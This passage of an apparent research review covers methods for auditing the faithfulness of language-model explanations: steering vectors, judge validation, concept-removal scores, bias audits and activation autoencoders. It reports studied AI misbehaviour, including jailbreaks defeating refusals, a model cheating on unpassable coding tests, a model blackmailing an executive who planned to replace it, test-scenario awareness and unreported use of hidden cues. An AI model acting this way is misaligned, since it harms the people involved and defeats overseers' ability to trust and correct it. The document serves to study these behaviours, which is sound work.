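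Researchers often use another language model to judge the text, and the judge needs testing too. Luo and colleagues compared theirs with three human raters on 1,368 responses. Its macro-F1 was .562, below the .80 they had required in advance. F1 for a category combines the share of the judge's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the categories. The judge's F1 was zero for at least one category. Luo and colleagues therefore based their main conclusions on the human ratings, which reversed the earlier results. Steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often but had almost no effect in Qwen. Gao and colleagues had more success with a panel of three judge models, whose scores correlated with human scores at .927 on 180 responses.

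### Specificity across conditions

The word "specific" has two meanings in this literature. Luo and colleagues ask whether an effect is due to the particular vector used, while Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether the vector changes only the intended behaviour. They divide the second question into three parts: whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves closely related behaviours, and whether it still preserves those related behaviours under unusual conditions.

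Their main case is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. They steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to be more helpful, using five methods, including difference of means. The related behaviour to preserve was refusing harmful requests. For the unusual condition, they put a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, before the harmful requests.

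Most of the vectors worked and looked safe in ordinary tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with difference of means raised compliance with harmless requests by 8 points on one dataset and 15 on another, while a 4-point drop in safety on plainly harmful requests was not significant. But when the harmful requests used jailbreaks, steering lowered safety from 55% to 27%. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, even though the training examples included harmful requests that the model should refuse. Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one, so the vector pushes the model to comply with both.

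They found the same pattern when they steered models to rely more on a supplied text than on what the models had learned in training. The models used relevant text more faithfully, but irrelevant text also misled them more often. An auditor who tests a vector only on ordinary questions could easily miss side effects like these.

### A checklist for reading a steering audit

Gao and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the claim. A claim that a score moved needs less support than a claim about which concept moved it. With that in mind, a reader can check the following:

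1. There are enough control directions for the p-value to reach the stated threshold.
2. The controls match the steering vector in their effect on unrelated text, and not just in length.
3. At least one family of controls comes from the same texts and procedure as the vector, and the audit reports A or the cosine similarities.
4. Reversing the vector reverses the effect.
5. The effect follows the meaning of the answers when their letters or labels change.
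6. The test includes cases in which a broad tendency, such as opposing the user, would give the wrong result.
7. The effect appears on new data and under unusual conditions, and in answers as well as scores.
8. The steered text is still coherent, and people have checked the judge's ratings.
9. If the audit found no effect, it also shows how large an effect it could have detected.

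## Testing whether a stated reason influenced the answer

A steering vector that passes these checks can test a stated reason directly. Suppose a model labels a contract clause "Survival", the category for duties that outlast the contract, and explains that the clause mentions payments still due after termination. If that reason influenced the answer, using the vector to weaken the concept of payments due after termination inside the model while it answers should make "Survival" less probable. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the concepts an explanation cites and combines the results into a score.

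### How the score works

The model gives its answer first. Bhan and colleagues then ask it for a simple explanation, so the text they test is a self-explanation.

The researchers start with a fixed list of concepts for each task, along with labels showing which texts contain which concepts. The list for contracts includes "notice periods" and "termination rights". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the explanation and judges whether it treats each concept as relevant to the chosen category. To save computation, the researchers ask only about concepts in the original text.

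For each concept, they compute a difference-of-means vector at every layer from the last-token activations of texts with and without the concept. They keep the layers where the vector detects the concept with an F1 above 60%. This is a sensible way to choose layers because it doesn't depend on the effect of steering. *What Would Falsify It?* warns against picking the layer where an intervention works and then reporting that it works there.

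Next, they subtract a growing fraction of the vector v from the activation h while the model answers:

h′ = h − λ·v

The fraction λ goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Because v keeps its full length, λ = 1 moves the activation by the whole distance between the two group averages. At each step they record the probability of the original answer, and then they fit a straight line:

probability = β₀ + β₁·λ

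The slope β₁ estimates how much full removal changes the probability. If the slope isn't significantly different from zero in a t-test at the 1% level, the researchers set the concept's importance to zero. The score is the fraction of cited concepts that matter.

In one of the paper's examples, an explanation of a contract clause cites post-termination obligations, the duration of surviving terms, and the survival of payment obligations. Two of the three influenced the answer, so the explanation scored 0.67. The probabilities below and the choice of which concept fails are made up to show how such a score arises.

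| Cited concept | No removal | Half removal | Full removal | Slope β₁ | Matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-termination obligations | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.30 | Yes |
| Duration of surviving terms | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.20 | Yes |
| Survival of payment obligations | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.00 | No |

### The sign and the significance test

Both concepts that matter have negative slopes, because removing support for an answer lowers its probability. But the paper's formula counts a concept only if β₁ > 0. Taken literally, the formula would give this explanation a score of 0 and would count a concept whose removal made the model more confident.

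The error may be only in the write-up. The paper also describes an alternative, gradient-based measure, for which the same rule would be correct because a positive value means that more of the concept raises the probability. The results also suggest that the calculation used the sensible sign. Bhan and colleagues report that "companies" often appears in explanations they scored as unfaithful when the model had classified an article as "world" news. Weakening "companies" should, if anything, make "world" more probable, so the rule as written would tend to count the concept as faithful. This evidence is indirect, so the sign is worth checking before reusing the method.

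The t-test is also an odd choice, because it is normally used to check whether random noise could have produced a slope, and a model's probabilities for a fixed text and a fixed λ contain almost no noise. The points deviate from the line mainly because the true response is curved, so the test largely measures how straight the response is. With eleven values of λ, a perfectly straight decline from 0.900 to 0.899 passes easily, but a probability that stays at 0.9 until the last step and then drops to 0.1 fails, with a p-value of about 0.12, even though full removal has overturned the answer. A minimum change in log odds, set in advance, would be a better criterion.

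### Results on news articles and contracts

Bhan and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two datasets of 4,000 texts each. AGNews contains news articles on world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. Ledgar contains contract clauses, also in four categories. The table gives average faithfulness scores separately for explanations of right and wrong answers.

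| Model | AGNews, right | AGNews, wrong | Ledgar, right | Ledgar, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral, 7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

The scores don't consistently rise or fall with model size. For right answers on AGNews, the mid-sized Gemma model scores highest, while on Ledgar the score falls slightly as the model grows. Explanations of right answers score higher than explanations of wrong ones in six of the eight comparisons, though sometimes by only a couple of points.

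Comparing models is difficult. The researchers keep only texts whose concepts a given model represents detectably, so each model may be tested on different texts. The removal could also be much stronger for a concept that is detectable at many layers than for one that is detectable at two, because each layer adds to the residual stream it receives. If the researchers subtract similar vectors at ten layers in turn, the total could approach ten times the distance between the groups.

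A score of 96% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If weakening concepts that the explanation didn't cite lowered the probability just as often, the high score would be weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. Bhan and colleagues report neither this comparison nor any control directions. They also use their scores to build a vector for faithfulness, so any errors in the scores would carry over to that vector.

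An experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* shows how much a control can matter. Although it tested a cue's influence on the explanation rather than the answer, it also intervened on a direction fitted to the activations. In one model, the direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95 and had a larger effect than a matched random direction in all three runs. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect.

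### Two-hop questions

Bhan and colleagues also score explanations of two-hop questions, but for these they read the model's activations instead of steering them. To complete "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed Persona is", a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman, the "bridge object", and then his country, Sweden. The researchers take the bridge object that the explanation names and look for it in the activations at the film's title, across seven layers in each Gemma model. They use Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model describe it. The explanation scores 1 if the bridge object it names appears in any of these descriptions and 0 otherwise.

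Examining the model's activations can catch errors that a test of the text alone would miss. When asked to name the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, one model correctly answered William Chomsky but explained that her husband was Morris Halle. Its activations pointed to Noam Chomsky, her actual husband. The explanation would have passed a text-only test that inserts "the spouse of" into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions a spouse.

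The researchers used 3,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. For right answers, the Gemma models' scores did rise with size here: 48.4% of explanations passed for the smallest model, 60.8% for the middle one and 68.8% for the largest. Mistral scored 51.1%. For wrong answers, the Gemma models scored between 55.0% and 60.2%, and Mistral scored 32.6%.

Detecting a bridge object doesn't show that the model used it. *What Would Falsify It?* makes this point about cues. Their words are in the prompt, so early layers can represent them even if nothing later depends on them. Failing to detect a bridge object is also ambiguous. Even when the answer was right, Patchscopes found the correct one in the activations only 48% to 65% of the time. In the other cases, the model may have gone straight from the film to the country, or Patchscopes may have missed the intermediate step.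 Steering could help show whether the model used the bridge object. If it did, replacing the representation of Bergman with one of Akira Kurosawa should shift the answer towards Japan.

Bhan and colleagues compared these scores with the models' behaviour. For example, if a faithful explanation names the wrong bridge object, telling the model the right one should be especially helpful. In three such checks on three Gemma models, their score did better than rival faithfulness measures in six of nine cases. In two of the nine, however, explanations that scored as faithful were less useful for diagnosing errors than those that scored as unfaithful. The checks covered only two-hop questions, so they don't validate the steering-based scores for news and contracts.

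### Removing a reason and adding one

Removing a concept tests whether it was necessary for the answer, while adding it tests whether it is sufficient to produce that answer for a text that would otherwise get a different one. *FACE* (2025), which describes a way to extract concepts from a model automatically, uses both tests. It measures how steeply accuracy falls as the most important concepts are deleted, and how quickly accuracy recovers as they are added back to a blank representation. An explanation can be faithful whether or not the answer is correct, so an auditor should track the probability of the model's own answer instead of accuracy.

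The right test depends on what the explanation means. If a model's stated reason for choosing "Survival" is that payments continue after termination, this means that the continuing payments counted in favour of the answer, not that the answer would have been different without them. An explanation can therefore be accurate even if its stated reason fails the removal test.

A concept can also pass the removal test without explaining much. If the model no longer recognised the text as part of a contract, "Survival" would probably become less likely, but so would "Amendments" and every other legal category. To test whether a concept explains the choice between two categories, the auditor can measure how removing it changes the odds of one against the other.

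### Two reasons that each suffice

Redundant reasons are a well-known problem for removal tests. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would break it. Removing only one throw doesn't stop the bottle from breaking, so testing the throws one at a time would suggest that neither rock broke it.

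A contract clause could likewise contain two features that each mark it as "Survival". Suppose the log odds of that answer are −1 without either feature. If the features add up, each might raise the log odds by 4. If either one is enough, the first might raise them by 4 and the second by nothing. The probabilities would then be:

| Features removed | The features add up | Either feature is enough |
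|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 95% |
| One | 95% | 95% |
| Both | 27% | 27% |

If the two features' effects on the log odds add together, removing one feature barely changes the probability but lowers the log odds from 7 to 3, so an auditor who records log odds will notice the effect. If either feature is enough by itself, removing one changes neither the probability nor the log odds. The auditor can find this redundancy by removing both features, or by adding one of them to a text that contains neither.

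Mueller recommends both remedies. He was writing mainly about tracing a behaviour to individual components of a network, where nobody can test every combination, but an explanation that cites three concepts has only seven combinations to test. The auditor still needs to check the combined vectors, since two vectors can behave differently together than separately.

It's unclear how common the problem is. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown fully redundant causes acting at the same time in large language models, where contributions usually add up. He also said it wasn't obvious how his argument applies to methods that erase concepts.

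Overlapping concepts can cause the opposite error. One explanation of a sports article scored 100% because both concepts it cited, "sport event" and "athletic competition", passed Bhan and colleagues' test. The two concepts are nearly the same, and if their vectors are too, subtracting either one removes much of the other. The explanation may therefore have received credit twice for one reason. The auditor can measure the cosine similarity between the vectors and count near-duplicates once.

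### Repair by later layers

The rest of the network can also compensate for a removal. Researchers have found backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when the usual ones stop working, and a similar kind of self-repair called the Hydra effect. Mueller treats both as cases of preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have.

Bhan and colleagues make compensation less likely by subtracting the vector at every layer where the concept is detectable, but only at the last token. The words that express the concept are usually earlier in the text, and the concept's representation there stays intact. Later layers can copy it back to the last token, so a concept might fail the test even though the answer depends on it.

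An auditor can check whether later layers restored the concept by measuring it there after the removal. If the concept has come back, the test was inconclusive, and the auditor should repeat it with the concept removed at every token. If the concept stays absent and the answer doesn't change, restoration can't explain the unchanged answer. The model could still be using another representation that the vector doesn't capture, and no single further test can exclude that.

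### Removing more than is there

Subtracting a fixed vector removes the same amount from every activation, regardless of how much of the concept it contains. In the earlier worked example, the steering vector (2,0,2) has a length of about 2.83. Measured along that vector, both negative texts are at 0, while the positive texts are at about 1.41 and 4.24. Full subtraction moves the first positive text from 1.41 to −1.41, lower than anything in the data, and the second from 4.24 to 1.41, still halfway between the group averages. A text that lacked the concept would move from 0 to −2.83.

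A drop in probability might then mean only that the activation has become abnormal. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) warns against judging faithfulness from samples unlike those the model normally handles. It uses activation patching instead, which replaces an activation with one from another run of the model. An auditor with a steering vector can do something similar by setting the activation's component along the vector to the average for the negative group. This changes each activation only as much as needed, and hardly changes it when the text lacks the concept. If the original effect disappears under this gentler removal, steering too far probably caused it.

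Bhan and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by testing only concepts that appear in the text. But their score then ignores any stated reason that is absent from the text, so an explanation that cites one real influence and two invented reasons would score 100%. Comparing the explanation with the text would reveal the inventions without any steering. An invented reason could still be faithful if the model had misread the text, in which case removing the concept's component should change the answer.

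### From average effects to single explanations

Bhan and colleagues measure the effect on one text at a time, which is better than averaging a concept's effect over a dataset. "Companies" might favour "business" in some articles and count against "world" in others, so its average effect on the model's answers could be close to zero even though it mattered every time. But the vector is still an average over many texts, so it may miss the concept if it takes an unusual form in the clause under test. In Braun's experiments, the same vector moved some answers in the intended direction and others in the opposite direction.

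Such errors matter more when judging a single explanation than when estimating an average score. Nobody has measured the real error rates, but suppose that 75 of 100 cited concepts mattered, and that the test is right 80% of the time whether or not a concept mattered. Then 60 of the 75 pass, along with 5 of the other 25. The overall score of 65% is fairly close to the true 75%, and a researcher who knew the error rates could correct it. But 15 of the 35 concepts that failed did matter, so an auditor who called all 35 of those stated reasons false would be wrong 43% of the time.

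A matched pair of texts would provide a second check on a single case. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues generate such pairs from an explicit causal model of how concepts such as gender and experience affect each other and the text. They change one concept, update the concepts that depend on it, and have a language model write the altered text. If the answer changes between the two texts as it does under steering, the evidence about that explanation is much stronger. If the results differ, neither is necessarily wrong, because changing the gender in the text may also change the work experience, whereas a good gender vector should not affect experience.

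When no second test is available, a cited concept that fails the test should be reported as "not established" for the particular intervention, layer and strength. *What Would Falsify It?* argues that a failed test supports no stronger conclusion. By that standard, a score of 67% means that the test confirmed two-thirds of the cited concepts, and the remaining third may still have influenced the answer.

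### What a perfect score can miss

The score covers only the concepts that an explanation cites. Suppose the model in the contract example also relied on a fourth concept that its explanation didn't mention, and removing it would lower the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.20. The score would still be 0.67. If the explanation had also left out the payment obligations, the score would rise to 1.00, although the explanation would still omit the largest influence.

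Bhan and colleagues' score can therefore detect explanations that cite a concept that had no effect on the answer, which *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls unsound, but not incomplete ones, which omit a concept that did have an effect. It also gives every cited concept the same weight, whatever its slope, so a model could get a perfect score by naming one factor with a small but real effect. To find omitted influences, an auditor has to test concepts that the explanation doesn't mention.

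## Finding influences that the explanation leaves out

To catch an omission like the men's wealth in GPT-4o's bake sale explanation, an auditor picks a factor that the model hasn't mentioned, builds a steering vector for it, and uses the vector to vary that factor while the model decides. If the decision changes and the explanation still doesn't mention the factor, the explanation has left out an influence.

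The main limit of this reverse audit is that it can only test factors that someone has already thought of. Gender and race are obvious candidates in a hiring tool, but most influences are less obvious, and testing the suspected factors can't rule out others that nobody suspected.

### Testing a suspected factor

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested how much gender and race influence simulated decisions about loans, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnoses.

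The researchers build the gender vector from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect common stereotypes and that are unrelated to the decisions. Each sentence's disparity score is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to its feminine and masculine readings. The researchers subtract the average activation of neutral sentences from every activation, then take a difference of means in which each sentence is weighted in proportion to its score. The method comes from their earlier paper, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), which compares layers by how well the vector tracks the disparity scores and separates the feminine and masculine groups, rather than by its effect on decisions.

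Before the test, the researchers remove any explicit mention of gender from the prompt or mark it as unknown. Then, at the chosen layer and every token position, they change the activation h to

h′ = h − ρ·u + λ·k·u, where ρ = (h − h₀)·u

u is the unit vector for gender, and h₀ is the average activation of the neutral sentences. Subtracting ρ·u moves every applicant to the same neutral point, which avoids removing more gender than the activation contains. The coefficient λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The constant k matches this range to the range of gender signal in a separate set of sentences.

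The sensitivity score is the slope of a straight line through the results. If the probability of a "bad credit" verdict falls steadily from 45% at λ = −1 to 35% at λ = 1, the score is −5 percentage points per unit. The auditor decides in advance how small a slope counts as negligible.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, along with models specialised in law, finance and medicine. For comparison, they ran the usual outside test, which changes the gender or race in the text. On admissions and medical questions, most models showed differences of less than one point in the outside test, and steering also gave low scores, so the method doesn't find bias everywhere.

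The loan decisions, based on 1,000 applicant profiles, were different. In the table, a negative number means the model rated women as bad risks less often than men.

| Model | Changing the stated gender | Changing the first name | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Finance model | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

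In Llama, changing the stated gender had almost no effect, while steering had a substantial one. In the finance model, the two methods gave opposite results about which gender was favoured. Cyberey and colleagues therefore ran another outside test, giving applicants first names but no stated gender. They used US records to find names that parents give only to girls or only to boys. These names produced a gap close to the steering score in Llama, and in the finance model the gap favoured the same gender as in the steering test. This is good evidence that steering had found a real influence that changing the stated gender didn't reveal.

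The direction of the bias is better supported than its size. The steering scores are slopes per unit of λ, so Llama's −5.11 means a difference of about 10 points between the two ends of the range, and that range needn't match the difference a real application would make. The name results are also oddly fragile. When the researchers included names that are at least 90% one gender, Llama's gap shrank from −4.26 to −1.26. A name that belongs to boys 95% of the time is hardly less masculine than one that always does, so the most extreme names may differ in something else, such as how rare they are. (The paper also gives two different figures for stated gender in Qwen, −1.30 and −1.78.)

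The trial results are harder to interpret. The only evidence in each case was something the defendant had said, in either African American Language or White Mainstream English. Switching to African American Language raised the legal model's conviction rate by 2.9 points, while steering towards the black end of a race vector raised it by 19.7 points. A second race vector, built from different texts, raised it by only 4.6 points. When the prompt stated that the defendant was black, the conviction rate was 14.7 points lower than for a white defendant. In all four models, steering towards black raised the conviction rate, but stating that the defendant was black lowered it.

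Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the models often associate a sentence with a different group from the one on its label. Another possible reason is that the first vector includes informality as well as race, since the researchers computed it from the same two collections of dialect texts that supplied the defendants' statements, though from different sentences. Adding informal writing to both sides of the contrastive set could test this.

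### Whether the other variables stayed put

If the gender vector also changed how the model reads an applicant's savings, the score would mix the two influences. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues computed the first-order Sobol' index, which measures how much of the variation in a model's output comes from one input variable:

S = variance of the average output as the variable changes / total variance of the output

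Credit history had an index of 0.33 in Llama without mention of gender, and 0.34 under steering. Across the five most important variables in each model, steering changed an index by at most 0.01, while stating the gender changed it by up to 0.02 and adding a first name by up to 0.07. So steering disturbed the role of the other variables less than editing the text did.

However, this check can miss a label confound. If the gender vector also contained a general preference for answering "Good", adding it would lower every applicant's probability of a bad verdict by a similar amount. This would change the sensitivity score but barely change each variable's share of the variance. Vectors can easily contain such a preference. Yuan and Vlachos's vector, for example, pushed the model towards one answer word. In the loan decisions, agreement with the name test makes this confound less likely, but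 there is no such agreement for the trials.

Cyberey and colleagues measured only the models' decisions and never asked them to justify a loan decision. The scores therefore show sensitivity to gender, but not whether the models' explanations are faithful. To test that, an auditor needs to collect an explanation from the same model for the same decision and check whether it mentions the factor that influenced the decision.

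### Reading the explanation as well

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) comes closer to doing both. Karvonen and Marks gave models résumés that were identical except for names and pronouns signalling race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in simple prompts, but adding details such as a company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The gaps consistently favoured black over white candidates and women over men.

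The researchers then read the chains of thought of three commercial models in conditions where their decisions were biased. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can produce longer trained reasoning, on the 63 résumés where its decision changed with the demographic signal, and again found no mentions. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. It criticized the résumé's format and the candidate's government background in both responses, but treated these as reasons to reject only Baker. Some of the 63 changes may have been borderline cases that any new name could have tipped, but that can't explain the overall gap of 10 to 11 points, which never came up in the reasoning.

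For the inside test, Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from a separate set of simple prompts and scaled each number in the vector by how much it normally varies. At every layer and token, they then set the activation's component along those directions to the midpoint between the two groups. In four open-weight models from Google and Mistral, this usually reduced the bias to under 1 point and always to under 2.5 points. It also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, such as Morehouse's, a historically black college. The directions came from names, so this is good evidence that they represent something more general than names.

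The intervention may have changed other things too. In Gemma-3 12B, the average acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Raising one racial group's rate to close a 12-point gap would add only 6 points to the average, and closing the smaller gender gap would add less. So at least some of the increase must have another cause.

Karvonen and Marks read the reasoning of commercial models, whose activations they couldn't edit, and edited the activations of open-weight models. Their evidence that race and gender affected the commercial models' decisions comes from changing the input text. To complete the audit, someone would need to edit the directions in a model whose reasoning omits race and show that its decisions change. In an exploratory analysis, they found signs of demographic features in later layers during chain-of-thought reasoning, but they warn that they had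 few models and many ways to pick out a pattern.

### Steering that leaves no trace in the text

Anthropic has access to both the activations and the reasoning of its Claude models. Its paper *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) computed a vector for each of 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on short stories the model had written about characters experiencing that emotion. Anthropic notes that the vectors don't show whether the model feels anything.

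In one experiment, the model faced programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. As it failed repeatedly, its activations moved further along the "desperate" direction, and furthest when it considered a shortcut. Adding the desperate vector increased cheating, and adding the calm vector reduced it. Subtracting the calm vector increased cheating as much as adding the desperate vector did, but it also produced outbursts in capital letters. With the desperate vector, in some cases the reasoning seemed methodical and the text contained no signs of emotion.

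In this experiment, the same model produces both the changed behavior and the text. The result still doesn't show that the model's explanation failed. Anthropic describes "some cases" without giving a rate, and calm wording doesn't make the model's account of why it cheated false. A model that writes "the tests all share a property, so a shortcut will pass" has given part of the real reason. The experiment does confirm that steering along a direction can change what a model does while its reasoning looks normal to a reader.

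A straight-line score can understate an influence, as the results for anger in a different test show. An early version of the model, playing an email assistant, learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding a moderate amount of the anger vector raised that rate, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. An auditor who fitted one slope to the blackmail rate could conclude that anger had little influence.

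### Proposing factors that nobody suspected

All of these researchers chose their factors in advance. To find unsuspected ones, an auditor needs a way to read activations without first deciding what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models for this purpose. The first model, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

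loss = ‖h − reconstruction(text)‖²

If the verbaliser's text leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstruction should be less accurate. The verbaliser and the model that reconstructs the activation both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

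The method helped to explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's texts referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the references began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". The references led the researchers to look for training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers in the original language, and they found some. An auditor would be unlikely to include a user's hidden Russian background in a list of factors to test.

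Auditors could also use a method that describes a difference between activations in words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and converted the difference into text, which named the word for most of the models. An auditor who doesn't know what separates two groups of decisions might apply the same method to the difference between the groups' mean activations, though the researchers didn't test this use.

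Such texts are only hypotheses, because they often contain invented details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, a news report on the method, general claims about a text's topic were accurate about 64% of the time, but specific claims such as quotations or numbers were accurate only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes and trusting claims more when they recur at several token positions. They could check accuracy only for claims about the input, because nobody can look up what a model represents about its situation.

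A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the description only has to contain enough information to regenerate the activation. In an artificial setting where the truth was known, verbalisers and reconstructors that trained together developed private codes, in which false wording carried the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so a code in the exact wording is unlikely, but these tests can't rule out false claims because a paraphrase can preserve them.

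*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses related evidence from an earlier system by Chalnev. The system's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying what the activations contained. More training may not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased even as the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour.

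### The Claude Opus 4.6 case

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it tested the model in another blackmail scenario. The model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and having an affair. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, the model declines to blackmail him. The Decoder describes the model's justification as ethical, and the model's reasoning never mentions a test. But the verbaliser's texts included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

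Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a scenario as a test, so the researchers checked whether their measurement rose and fell when it should. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, converted the activations at those tokens into text, and had another model judge whether each text indicated awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 texts did.

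The researchers compared the model's measured awareness of being tested in ordinary use and in evaluations. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of employees' programming sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test. The researchers also steered the model with a vector built from a prompt saying that it was being tested and a matched control prompt. In all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in each, although several of the differences were within the noise.

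Together, these comparisons are fairly strong evidence that the measure tracks something about tests. The steering result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the topic of the prompt. But the percentages aren't calibrated, and the rule of flagging a transcript when any one of 50 texts triggers the judge is arbitrary. If one text in a thousand triggered the judge by mistake, the measure would still flag about 5% of transcripts.

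The measure also performed worst on the blackmail evaluation. Across those transcripts, the model mentioned a test more often than the verbaliser detected one. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, and even activations next to an explicit mention produced texts that didn't refer to a test. So if the verbaliser's texts don't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

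### From a represented factor to a cause

Even if the model represented the blackmail scenario as a test, that may not be why it refused. It might have refused for the ethical reasons it gave, and done the same in a real company. Either reason might also have been enough on its own, as with the two features of the contract clause. The three comparisons only check whether the measure tracks test awareness, so they can't settle whether the refusal depended on that awareness.

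Another case from the same audit shows that a model can represent something that doesn't decide its answer. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 92, from the tool, and one for numbers ending in 91, from the model's own earlier calculation. Both were active, but the feature for 91 had more influence.

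Timing can also rule out a cause. In the same transcript, the verbaliser's texts mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

Intervening on the model provides the missing evidence, and the autoencoder can be used to build the steering vector. The researchers edit the verbaliser's text, use the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and subtract the original activation from the edited one. They tested this with a prompt that asks for a random odd number but contains a line of code that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, much like a model that uses a cue without reporting it. The verbaliser's texts did mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty"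 in those texts, averaged the resulting vectors over five samples, and added the average at the single token where the code ended. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

The edit contained no request for odd numbers, so the vector probably didn't just promote them. This supports the view that the represented reward influenced the choice. However, a random vector is a weak control, and the researchers describe the original behaviour as brittle.

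A failed intervention is harder to interpret. When the researchers edited a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the model changed its rhyme only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that reconstruction may lose part of it. If an auditor suppressed test awareness in the blackmail scenario and the model still refused, the intervention might have failed for any of these reasons, or test awareness might not have been why the model refused.

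Some evidence from other models suggests that awareness of a test can change behaviour. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, edited the chains of thought of reasoning models. Removing statements that the situation was a test made the models take covert actions more often, and adding such statements made them do so less often. This makes it more plausible that test awareness contributed to Opus 4.6's refusal. But those researchers changed text that the models could read, whereas in the Kyle transcript the awareness appeared only in the activations. Testing its influence there would require steering against it in the same scenario and counting how often the model attempted blackmail.

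## Changing the answer and reading the explanation that follows

An auditor can also steer the answer itself and read the reasoning that the model then writes. The auditor finds a direction in the model's activations that predicts the answer before the model has written any reasoning, and steers along it towards the opposite answer. If the chain of thought determines the answer, the model should often still reach its original answer, whereas if the reasoning is post-hoc, the model should justify whichever answer it is steered towards.

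Lanham and colleagues looked for post-hoc reasoning by cutting and corrupting the text. Steering offers a way to look for the settled answer itself.

### Reading the answer in advance

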